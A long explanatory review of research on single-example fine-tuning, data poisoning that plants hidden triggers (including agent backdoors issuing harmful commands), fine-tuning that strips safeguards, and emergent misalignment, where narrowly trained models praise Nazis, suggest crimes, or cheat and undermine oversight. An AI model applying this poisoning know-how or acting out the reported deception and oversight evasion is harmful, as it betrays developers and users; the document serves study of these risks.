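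Training on one problem beat training on the larger set of 1,120 because about two-fifths of that set were solvable problems, on which the student and teacher already agreed, so they contributed little to the training. When Li and Gu used 672 unanswerable problems instead, the 4-billion-weight model scored 86.0%, practically the same as with one, so a single problem was probably no better than hundreds of unanswerable ones.

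But the training also made this model worse on answerable questions. The share it wrongly declined rose from zero to 3.2%, or about 11 of 340, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. This decline doesn't show in the overall score because more than half the test questions were unanswerable. At these accuracies, the trained model would give fewer correct responses than the original if fewer than about 8% of the questions were unanswerable, and fewer than the model trained on 1,120 problems if fewer than about 24% were.

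The smallest model gained less. It reached 80.4% after four updates, but more training on the same example apparently undid part of the improvement, and it fell to 73.1% after ten, below what the instruction alone achieved. Li and Gu attribute the drop to excess caution, but the final model wrongly declined to answer only 0.3% of answerable questions, the same share as before training. Only 64.1% of its responses to unanswerable questions were correct.

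### Which examples worked

To find out what the model was learning from, Li and Gu repeated the training on Qwen3-4B with other single prompts. The most informative was the payphone problem with its missing sentence restored and the wording otherwise unchanged. After training on it, the model scored 66.1%, about the same as the original model's 66.9%. Ten updates on an arithmetic problem about telephones were therefore not enough to produce the change.

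The missing information didn't have to be mathematical. Li and Gu wrote five short prompts with no numbers, such as one asking which unnamed cause had produced an unnamed outcome. Training on these gave scores from 76.3% to 85.3%, with an average of 80.7%. A prompt that asked the model to answer "a general question", without supplying the question, gave a score of 83.2%. It also slightly raised accuracy on answerable questions, so it may offer a better trade-off than the payphone problem.

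One control fits this explanation less well. Training on a solvable problem about picking apples raised the score by seven points, to 74.3%, and raised correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 60.9%. Li and Gu count this as a failure to transfer because the gain is much smaller than the gain from the payphone problem, but it suggests that some of the effect can occur without a missing premise.

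Some unanswerable prompts had almost no effect. Li and Gu ranked 599 unanswerable prompts by how much the student and teacher disagreed before training, then tried two each from the top, middle and bottom. The average scores were 83.2%, 81.9% and 67.5%. Even the instructed teacher did not readily call the bottom two problems unanswerable, so the student had little to learn from it.

The payphone problem ranked only 541st but gave a better result than any of the six. Initial disagreement seems useful for ruling out ineffective examples but not for finding the best one. The payphone problem's 86.6% is also the highest result from any single prompt tried, so it is a better guide to what a good example can do than to what a typical one will do.

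### What changed inside the model

Li and Gu's further tests suggest that the model could already spot missing information before training, and that training mainly made it less likely to answer anyway. Before training, its written reasoning identified the problem in 316 of the 404 unanswerable cases, but it still gave an unsupported answer in 135 of those 316 (42.7%). After training, it identified the problem in 356 cases and gave an unsupported answer in only 16 of them (4.5%).

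A test of the model's internal activity supports the same conclusion. Li and Gu used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. They fitted the probes to the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 on the trained one. The original model therefore already contained this information, and the probes could detect it about as easily after training.

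They also examined the direction in which the payphone problem pushed the weights. The gradient for each weight matrix is itself a matrix, which can be split into independent directions with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . Its effective rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

This measure equals 1 if the gradient lies entirely in one direction, and 4 if it is spread evenly over four. It could be a thousand or more for matrices of this size, but the median across 252 matrices in Qwen3-4B was 1.46. The gradient from the payphone problem therefore pushed a typical matrix mainly in a single direction.

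The payphone gradient was similar in direction to the average gradient from a separate set of unanswerable questions, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). Its similarity was only 0.05 to the gradient for learning correct solutions and −0.03 to the gradient for refusing harmful requests. This fits the small loss of accuracy on answerable questions. The trained model also refused 63 of 64 harmful test requests, compared with 60 before training.

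These figures warrant caution. The effective rank for the whole set of unanswerable questions was even lower, at 1.37, so a low-rank gradient is not unique to training on one example. The solvable payphone problem also had a similarity of 0.52 to that set, although training on it did not help. The measurements are also of the initial gradient, before any training. By the end of training, the total weight changes from the single problem and from the larger training set had a similarity of only 0.16 in Qwen3-4B, even though the two runs led to similar behaviour.

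Li and Gu's experiment is good evidence that one example can have a broad effect, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. They measured the new tendency immediately after the tenth update and did not test whether it survives unrelated fine-tuning, further post-training or counter-training.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

A year earlier, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported a large effect from training on one mathematics problem without a teacher model. A program compared each final answer with the listed answer and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 otherwise.

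The method, called GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem. An answer with reward r gets the weight (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards are the same and the group has no effect.

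Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that had already seen a great deal of mathematical text, on a single geometry problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training instead on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

Training on another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, worked about as well. The model could already get nearly all the way to the answer before training. The listed answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong, since the correct value is about 12.7.

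Training on one example still meant presenting it a huge number of times. Each step used 1,024 sampled answers, and the model trained on the sail problem did best on MATH500 at step 1,860, after about 1.9 million answers. Li and Gu used 320. Choosing the problem also required more than one example, because Wang and colleagues first trained a model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its success on each had varied. The choice wasn't critical, though, since most of the other single problems they tried raised MATH500 accuracy by roughly 30 points or more. The exceptions were a problem with a wrong listed answer and one so difficult that the model almost never earned a reward.

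The model mastered its one training problem before step 100, but its accuracy on other problems kept rising. With the geometry problem, its average accuracy rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. This seems to be partly because the training objective includes a term that encourages varied answers. Without it, training on the sail problem brought little improvement after step 150.

Very late in training, the model's reasoning on the sail problem, its only training example, turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. Its answers to test problems stayed readable, and it kept its general improvement, still getting 74% of MATH500 right. In Howard and Whitaker's experiment, by contrast, the loss on seen questions fell while the loss on new ones rose.

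### Did the model learn anything new?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already in the model and that training brought it out. Some of their results support this strongly. When they removed the reward and kept only the term that encourages varied answers, 20 training steps raised MATH500 accuracy to 63.4%. When they replaced the sail problem's answer with a number the model could never guess, accuracy still reached 64.4%, compared with 74.8% for the listed answer. So about 70% of the improvement was possible without any information about the right answer.

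Much of that improvement may come from the model presenting its answers better. The original model sometimes ended in repetitive text without a final answer, which a grading program marks as wrong. Wang and colleagues say that fixing such problems may account for most of the gain from some examples and a similarly large part of the gain from the full dataset, but they find that the sail problem gives a clear further improvement. The effect also depends heavily on the model. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the sail problem raised the average over the six benchmarks only from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it to just 19.8%.

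Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, offer a mathematical argument that this kind of training can only strengthen what is already there. Their objective rewards correct answers and penalises departures from the original model, with a weight β on the penalty. If the original model answers a question correctly with probability Q, the best possible model under this objective does so with probability

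Qa / (1 − Q + Qa), where a = e^(1/β).

If a is 20, an accuracy of 30% on a question rises to about 90%, but an accuracy of 0.1% rises only to about 2%. An accuracy of zero stays at zero.

The proof is sound, but its implications are limited. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, and the limit is tight only when the penalty is fairly strong. Wang and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which would make *a* about e^1000, large enough to turn many very unlikely answers into near certainties. The formula also treats each question separately, so it can't explain why training on one question improves answers to others. Ni and colleagues tested this more directly by training small models from scratch on artificial puzzles. Reinforcement learning helped with a new kind of puzzle only if pretraining had included enough related material.

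Rahman and colleagues found the same dependence in larger models. Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B approached its maximum reward after 302 steps, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on a 500-problem test. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct approached its maximum in 55 steps but gained only 10.8 points, and it often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. When they trained the untuned version of the Llama model further on mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, it too could generalise from very little data. In another run, training on eight puzzles about graphs raised a larger Qwen model's score on the mathematics test by 21 points, which is hard to explain unless the model already had much of the mathematical ability.

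The content of the example still matters. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects helped more than any natural one. Some examples are evidently better than others at bringing out general reasoning, though this doesn't show that the model learned any physics from them.

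A separate teacher model can supply information the student lacks. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with more mathematical training than the student. After 300 steps on one problem, the student scored 68.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 69.8% after training on about 17,000 problems. The single problem produced 87% of the larger set's gain, though that share had dropped to 72% by step 1,000. A problem the student never solved worked as well as one it always solved.

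Calling this "one example" is slightly misleading, because the student wrote 64 answers at each step, or 19,200 in 300 steps, and the teacher provided a target at every token. Fu and colleagues sorted the situations that arise in the students' answers into 200 groups and found that answers to a single problem covered 71.5% of them. Sixteen varied problems covered 98.9%, and training on them matched the full dataset's accuracy. Even a nearly empty prompt that only started the student reasoning worked about as well as real problems. The prompt mainly served to produce text for the teacher to correct, and most of the information came from the teacher.

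On balance, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on one example mostly brings out abilities the model already has. That makes it less impressive as a way to teach mathematics, but it doesn't count against the idea that one example can create a disposition, as the payphone problem did in Li and Gu's model.

It is harder to tell a broad disposition from a shortcut that works on many tests. Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. The model's BBQ score rose from 79.9% to 92.9%, and it also improved on four other fairness benchmarks. Putting the same example in the prompt, without any training, raised the BBQ score to 99.0%.

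Deng and colleagues argue that instead of becoming fairer, the model learned to reply that there was not enough information whenever the text didn't point to a particular person, which the benchmark rewards. This is a worry for research on abstention. Li and Gu's model can't be following quite so crude a rule, because it still answered most answerable questions correctly, but its good scores on seven benchmarks don't guarantee that it will abstain sensibly elsewhere.

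### Weakening safeguards

Very small training sets can also make a model more harmful. In 2023, Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of a Llama model by training it on only ten harmful conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported the same kind of effect from training 15 open models, each with 7 to 20 billion weights, on a single prompt. The prompt asked for a fake news article that could cause panic, and it didn't mention violence or illegal activity. The models became more willing to help with many other kinds of harmful request.

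Like the change in abstention, this is a broad change from one distinct example, but it is one that developers want to prevent. Social bias may be as easy to shift. Li and Gu cite *It Takes One to Bias Them All* (2026) as a case in which reinforcement learning on one example shifted it. But Zhang et al. (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report using a single example to restore safeguards that harmful fine-tuning had removed.

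## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a hidden trigger?

The single-example experiments trained a model on almost nothing else. A developer's real training data can contain many millions of documents, and a handful of unusual ones might have little effect. Research on data poisoning tests this. In a poisoning attack, an outsider slips examples into data that someone else will train on, hoping to change how the resulting model behaves. Many of these studies plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only with its trigger, because it is hard for the developer to notice.

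### The older measure, a share of the data

Early work on language models mostly poisoned fine-tuning datasets, which are small. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion weights to classify texts, using ten datasets of about 500 examples each. They included between 20 and 400 poisoned examples, which taught the models to treat any text containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. The two most fully tested models, with 3 and 11 billion weights, misjudged nearly all negative texts containing the phrase on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data.

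Wan and colleagues report that as few as 100 poisoned examples could be enough to plant a hidden trigger. Those examples made up about 2% of the training set, and training ran for ten epochs, so the model saw poisoned examples 1,000 times. Model size also mattered. With 100 examples, the 3-billion-weight model made the planted mistake more than twice as often as the 770-million-weight one.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about pretraining, where developers collect text from the web and can't check it all. They assumed an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, usually 0.1%. Their models had from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, and each trained on 100 billion tokens, so at 0.1% the attacker supplied 100 million. The simplest of the four behaviours they planted, writing gibberish after a trigger, still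 worked at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data always changed together. The experiment couldn't show which of them mattered.

Whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters most for large models, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, if an attacker needs 0.1% of the data and each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, poisoning a model with 600 million weights takes about 7,000 documents, and poisoning one with 13 billion takes about 155,000. Larger models would then be harder to poison. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger model is no harder to poison, and the documents are easier to hide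 in its larger dataset.

### 250 documents at every size tested

To separate the two quantities, Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in turn, scattered at random through the data, and ran each setup three times, which made 72 models.

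The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This isn't especially dangerous, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, without first training the model to be an assistant.

The measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp[ −(1/T) Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens) ],

the exponential of the average loss. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if every token had a probability of 0.01, it is 100. Ordinary prose scores low because each word narrows down what can come next, while random tokens score high. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. They treat a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is then visibly damaged.

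With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size by the end of training, even though the poisoned share of the training data varied more than twentyfold across sizes. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

The number needed is only roughly constant, according to curves published by Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study. With 250 documents, the 600-million-weight model responded last, about three-quarters of the way through training, and ended with a rise of about 240, compared with around 400 to 500 for the larger models. Its backdoor was the weakest even though poison made up the largest share of its training data, which is the opposite of what we would expect from dilution. With 500 documents, the difference disappeared. The two largest models began to respond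 after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have fallen just short of what they needed.

In the main comparison, larger models also train on more clean text. More clean text might make an attack harder while a larger model makes it easier, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the text help rule this out. When model size was fixed and clean text varied fourfold, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

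### Changing the behaviour and the stage of training

Souly and colleagues' switch from English to German is a harder test than gibberish, because the model has to keep making sense in another language. To save computation, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published copies from many points in its pretraining. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen.

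The exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples when each poisoned batch contained more of them. This fits the hypothesis that learning the backdoor depends on the number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Each batch held 1,024 samples, and in a poisoned batch 10%, 25% or 50% of them carried the backdoor. If the model needed five such steps, it would need about 510 poisoned samples at a density of 10% and 2,560 at 50%.

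The hypothesis is plausible, because spreading the poisoned documents over several batches lets the model adjust, make new errors and adjust again. It also affects how to read the main result, since in the large pretraining runs almost every poisoned document was the only one in its batch. The number of poisoned documents was practically the same as the number of gradient steps that included one, so we can't tell from the 72 models which of the two is constant.

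The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples it took to plant the trigger. They found the same with GPT-3.5, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

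They also searched for a simple formula that fitted the results. For Llama, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, it was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed grows with log log n, slowly enough that "near-constant" is a fair description. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one shouldn't be used to predict what happens with much larger datasets.

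Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 20 poisoned examples were too few, and the model needed more after training on 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. So the number needed is independent of the amount of clean data only under some conditions, including the most realistic one, in which the poison is scattered at random. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the effect of order.

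Tan, Huang and Li (2025), a separate group, found a similar threshold in fine-tuning. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, they trained models to respond to a trigger with a word of agreement. About 50 poisoned examples were enough, largely regardless of whether the dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 examples or the model had 1 or 8 billion weights. After agreeing, the Llama models often went on to answer harmful requests, which the training examples had never shown them doing, whereas GPT-3.5 stopped. So even when a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough to teach the response, the same may not be true of its wider effects.

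### Why clean text fails to dilute the poison

The idea that clean data dilutes poison is reasonable, and a simple model shows when it would be right. Suppose each poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and the behaviour by an amount a, and each clean document weakens the link by a small fraction b of its current strength. If poisoned documents are a small share π of the data, the strength eventually levels off where the gains and losses balance, at about

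πa / b.

In that case, only the share of poisoned documents matters in the long run, and a number of them that was barely enough in one dataset would fail in a dataset twenty times as large. But if b is very close to zero, training ends long before the strength levels off. After n poisoned documents, the strength is about na, however much clean text came between them.

For a rare trigger, b should be small. The model learns to predict what follows the trigger, and in its training data that is almost always gibberish, whether there are a million other documents or a billion. Documents without the trigger provide little evidence against that prediction. They can still weaken the link between the trigger and gibberish because they change the same weights, and these backdoors do fade slowly under clean training. A poisoned document arrived about once every 48 million tokens in the 600-million-weight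 model's training, and about once every billion tokens in the 13-billion-weight model's. The results suggest that the link weakened little even over the longer gap.

This explanation implies that a constant number of poisoned documents should be less reliable when clean data often contradicts the poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, provide a partial test. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no special trigger. The model also learns about both companies from clean web text. They report the poison as a share of the training data, but we can calculate the amounts because they used about 40 training tokens per weight.

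| Model size | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 0.60 million | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million | 11.2 points |

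In the first two pairs of rows, similar amounts of poison had similar effects even though the poison's share of the data differed tenfold. The last pair fits this pattern less well, but the amount still predicts the effect better than the share does. At a constant share of 0.01%, the shift grew from 9.5 points in the smallest model to 18.7 in the largest. However, clean web text may seldom compare the companies as directly as the test does, in which case little of the data opposed the poison.

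These figures also include many repeats, because each model's poison came from only 40 distinct examples. If an example has about 50 tokens, then 0.26 million tokens is about 5,200 presentations, or 130 of each example. Souly and colleagues presented each of their 250 documents only once.

Another possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that this could offset any dilution. The explanation fits Wan and colleagues' results and the slow start of the 600-million-weight model, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents needed also stayed nearly constant when only the amount of clean data changed.

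The constant count has also prompted theoretical work. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a single artificial neuron that learns to sort points into two groups. An attacker mislabels a fraction π of the points in one group and shifts them by a distance that represents how conspicuous the trigger is. If the neuron can only weigh features it already has, the distance needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), so cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth requires a distance 10 times as large. If the neuron can also learn a new feature, the distance scales as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a distance only about 3 times as large.

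This is an interesting suggestion about why neural networks are so easy to poison, because the ability to learn new features is a large part of what makes them useful. But it doesn't explain why the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a smaller share of poisoned data still makes the attack harder, though not by as much. The mathematics also assumes unlimited data, so there is no document count that could stay constant. And the model is a single neuron, which is far simpler than a language model.

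The poisoned share of the training data can still be the right measure for other kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as that share grows, measured as the relative increase in perplexity over an unpoisoned model. It does not test any trigger. This kind of damage can depend on the share even if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, because 250 documents can plant a trigger while barely affecting the model's performance on ordinary text.

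### Harder behaviours and larger models

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated ones need more data. In October 2026, two members of that team and several other researchers reported a much harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a particular harmful command when a trigger was present.

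At this task, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three sizes. With 2,500, the finished agents produced the command on at most 1.4% of test prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced it. These documents were short, at roughly 200 tokens each, which explains part of the difference from the gibberish result. But 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that had been enough for gibberish, so length can't explain all of it.

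Hu and colleagues measured success after all of post-training, so a low success rate could mean either that the poisoned documents never planted the behaviour or that later training removed it. Their results with few poisoned documents are also noisy, because each comes from a single run. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the same kind of trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. We can't tell from these runs whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour.

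The attack did work when Hu and colleagues used much more poison, 0.1% of the data or roughly 500,000 documents. The most effective trigger then succeeded on 13%, 52% and 93% of prompts in the three models, from smallest to largest. All three had trained on 100 billion tokens, so they saw the same share and amount of poison. This supports the idea that larger models learn a planted association more easily.

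Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that harder behaviours need more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model 161 times on another harmful behaviour for agents. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate. Whether the model learned the behaviour depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved without the trigger too.

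| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Agreeing to a request | Fine-tuning | About 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German (GPT-3.5) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 |
| Wan and colleagues | Judging a text positive | Fine-tuning | About 100, ten presentations each |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 250 worked, 100 did not |
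| Pallakonda and colleagues | Harmful action by an agent | Fine-tuning | At least 750, often 1,000 or more |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command by an agent | Pretraining, tested after post-training | 250 failed, 2,500 rarely worked |

The studies define success differently, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. For a given behaviour and training method, the number of poisoned documents needed seems to depend little on the amount of clean data. But it can be many times larger for one behaviour than for another, so the figure of 250 probably doesn't hold in general.

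The figure of 250 also counts only documents that reach the model. Developers filter web text heavily before training on it. Graf and colleagues simulated this process for text that outsiders add to other people's web pages, and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in the final dataset. An attacker would need to add text to between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation, but it takes much more work than writing 250 documents.

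It is also uncertain how far the result extends to larger models. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, but developers now often pretrain on trillions. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would appear about 40 billion tokens apart on average, nearly forty times as far apart as in that model's training data. Forgetting too slow to notice in their experiments could matter over gaps that long. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, which some planted behaviours survive.

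## When does a narrow lesson change behaviour broadly?

Most poisoning studies test for the behaviour that the poisoned examples contain, such as gibberish after a trigger phrase. Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that appears in none of the examples. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 that training a model to write insecure computer code made it hostile and dishonest in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and the term now covers any broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

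### Six thousand insecure programs

One training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. After OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on this set, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

In the most quoted result, the model gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 20% of the time. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose those questions afterwards, because they drew out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how often the change appears. A 6% rate is still a large increase, because the model almost never gave such answers before.

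Two control datasets helped to show what caused the broad misalignment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control had the same answers as the main dataset, so learning to write insecure code can't be enough by itself to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from what an answer implies about the assistant's intentions, and giving a student flawed code they asked for doesn't imply bad intentions.

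They also trained models on sets of 500, 2,000 and 6,000 examples, repeating the smaller sets to keep the number of training steps the same. Each of the 500 examples was therefore seen about twelve times, and each of the 2,000 about three times. Models trained on fewer distinct examples were less misaligned.

So repetition did not make up for a lack of variety, and this dataset contained more than a few examples. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards with ten conversations, but those conversations showed the model complying with harmful requests, and they tested whether it complied with others. Hostile opinions are much further from flawed Python than one harmful request is from another. A change that far from the training data may require more varied examples, because a model can lower its loss on less varied ones by memorising them.

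### Bad advice and rewarded mistakes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

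Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

The team repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. That version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect is not simply the loss of a learned habit of refusing.

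Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when a grader rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. This helps to rule out the explanation that the earlier models picked up traces of a generally bad character from their training text. The wrong answers in a fine-tuning set usually come from a model told to give bad answers, so they might carry such traces, but a reward is only a number and carries far less information. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents something like it, and they identify internal features that resemble a "toxic persona".

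How broadly behaviour changes depends on what training rewards. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become misaligned on the main test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (about 1,500) were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75% (about 4,500 insecure programs). The datasets were all the same size, so these runs can't show whether the number of bad examples or their share matters.

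A model that does well on the standard questions may still have learned the broad behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the mixture was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3%.

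The ordinary conversation looked very different from the coding data, so the model could learn to behave badly only when a prompt resembled a coding task. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers to the same kinds of question, so their model had no such cue. This may be why adding 10% ordinary conversation nearly eliminated misalignment on the standard questions in the first study, while some remained in Wang and colleagues' study when 25% of the data was secure code.

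The cue can also be a subject rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The misalignment extended well beyond recipes but appeared only when the prompt related to the sea.

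### Old bird names and other harmless facts

Harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour broadly. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called weird generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with names that are no longer in use. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 208 names, all taken from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America*. The model began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026).

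In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each detail was harmless and fitted many other people. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Training ran for seven epochs, so the model saw each example seven times. When a test question included the formatting instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and became more broadly misaligned. Without the instruction, it behaved normally.

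This is far fewer examples than the 6,000 insecure programs, probably because the model had already learned about Hitler in pretraining. The examples only had to make his identity a better guide to the right answers than the model's usual one. Like the single mathematics problem in Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiment, the dataset seems to draw on something the model already had.

A third dataset contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so a developer who searched it for harmful examples would find none. Betley and colleagues used it to train a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the good Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's bad Terminator.

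The evidence from open models is more mixed. Betley and colleagues found that the bird names had a much weaker effect on them. But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced a related result in Qwen3-14B. After the model learned to answer numbers with place names such as Danzig, it brought up German nationalism in other conversations.

Clarke and colleagues found that an open model may need contrasting examples before it learns the broad behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an outdated name. The model took on a 19th-century persona in only 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked for a bird and got a name still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for other users stayed low.

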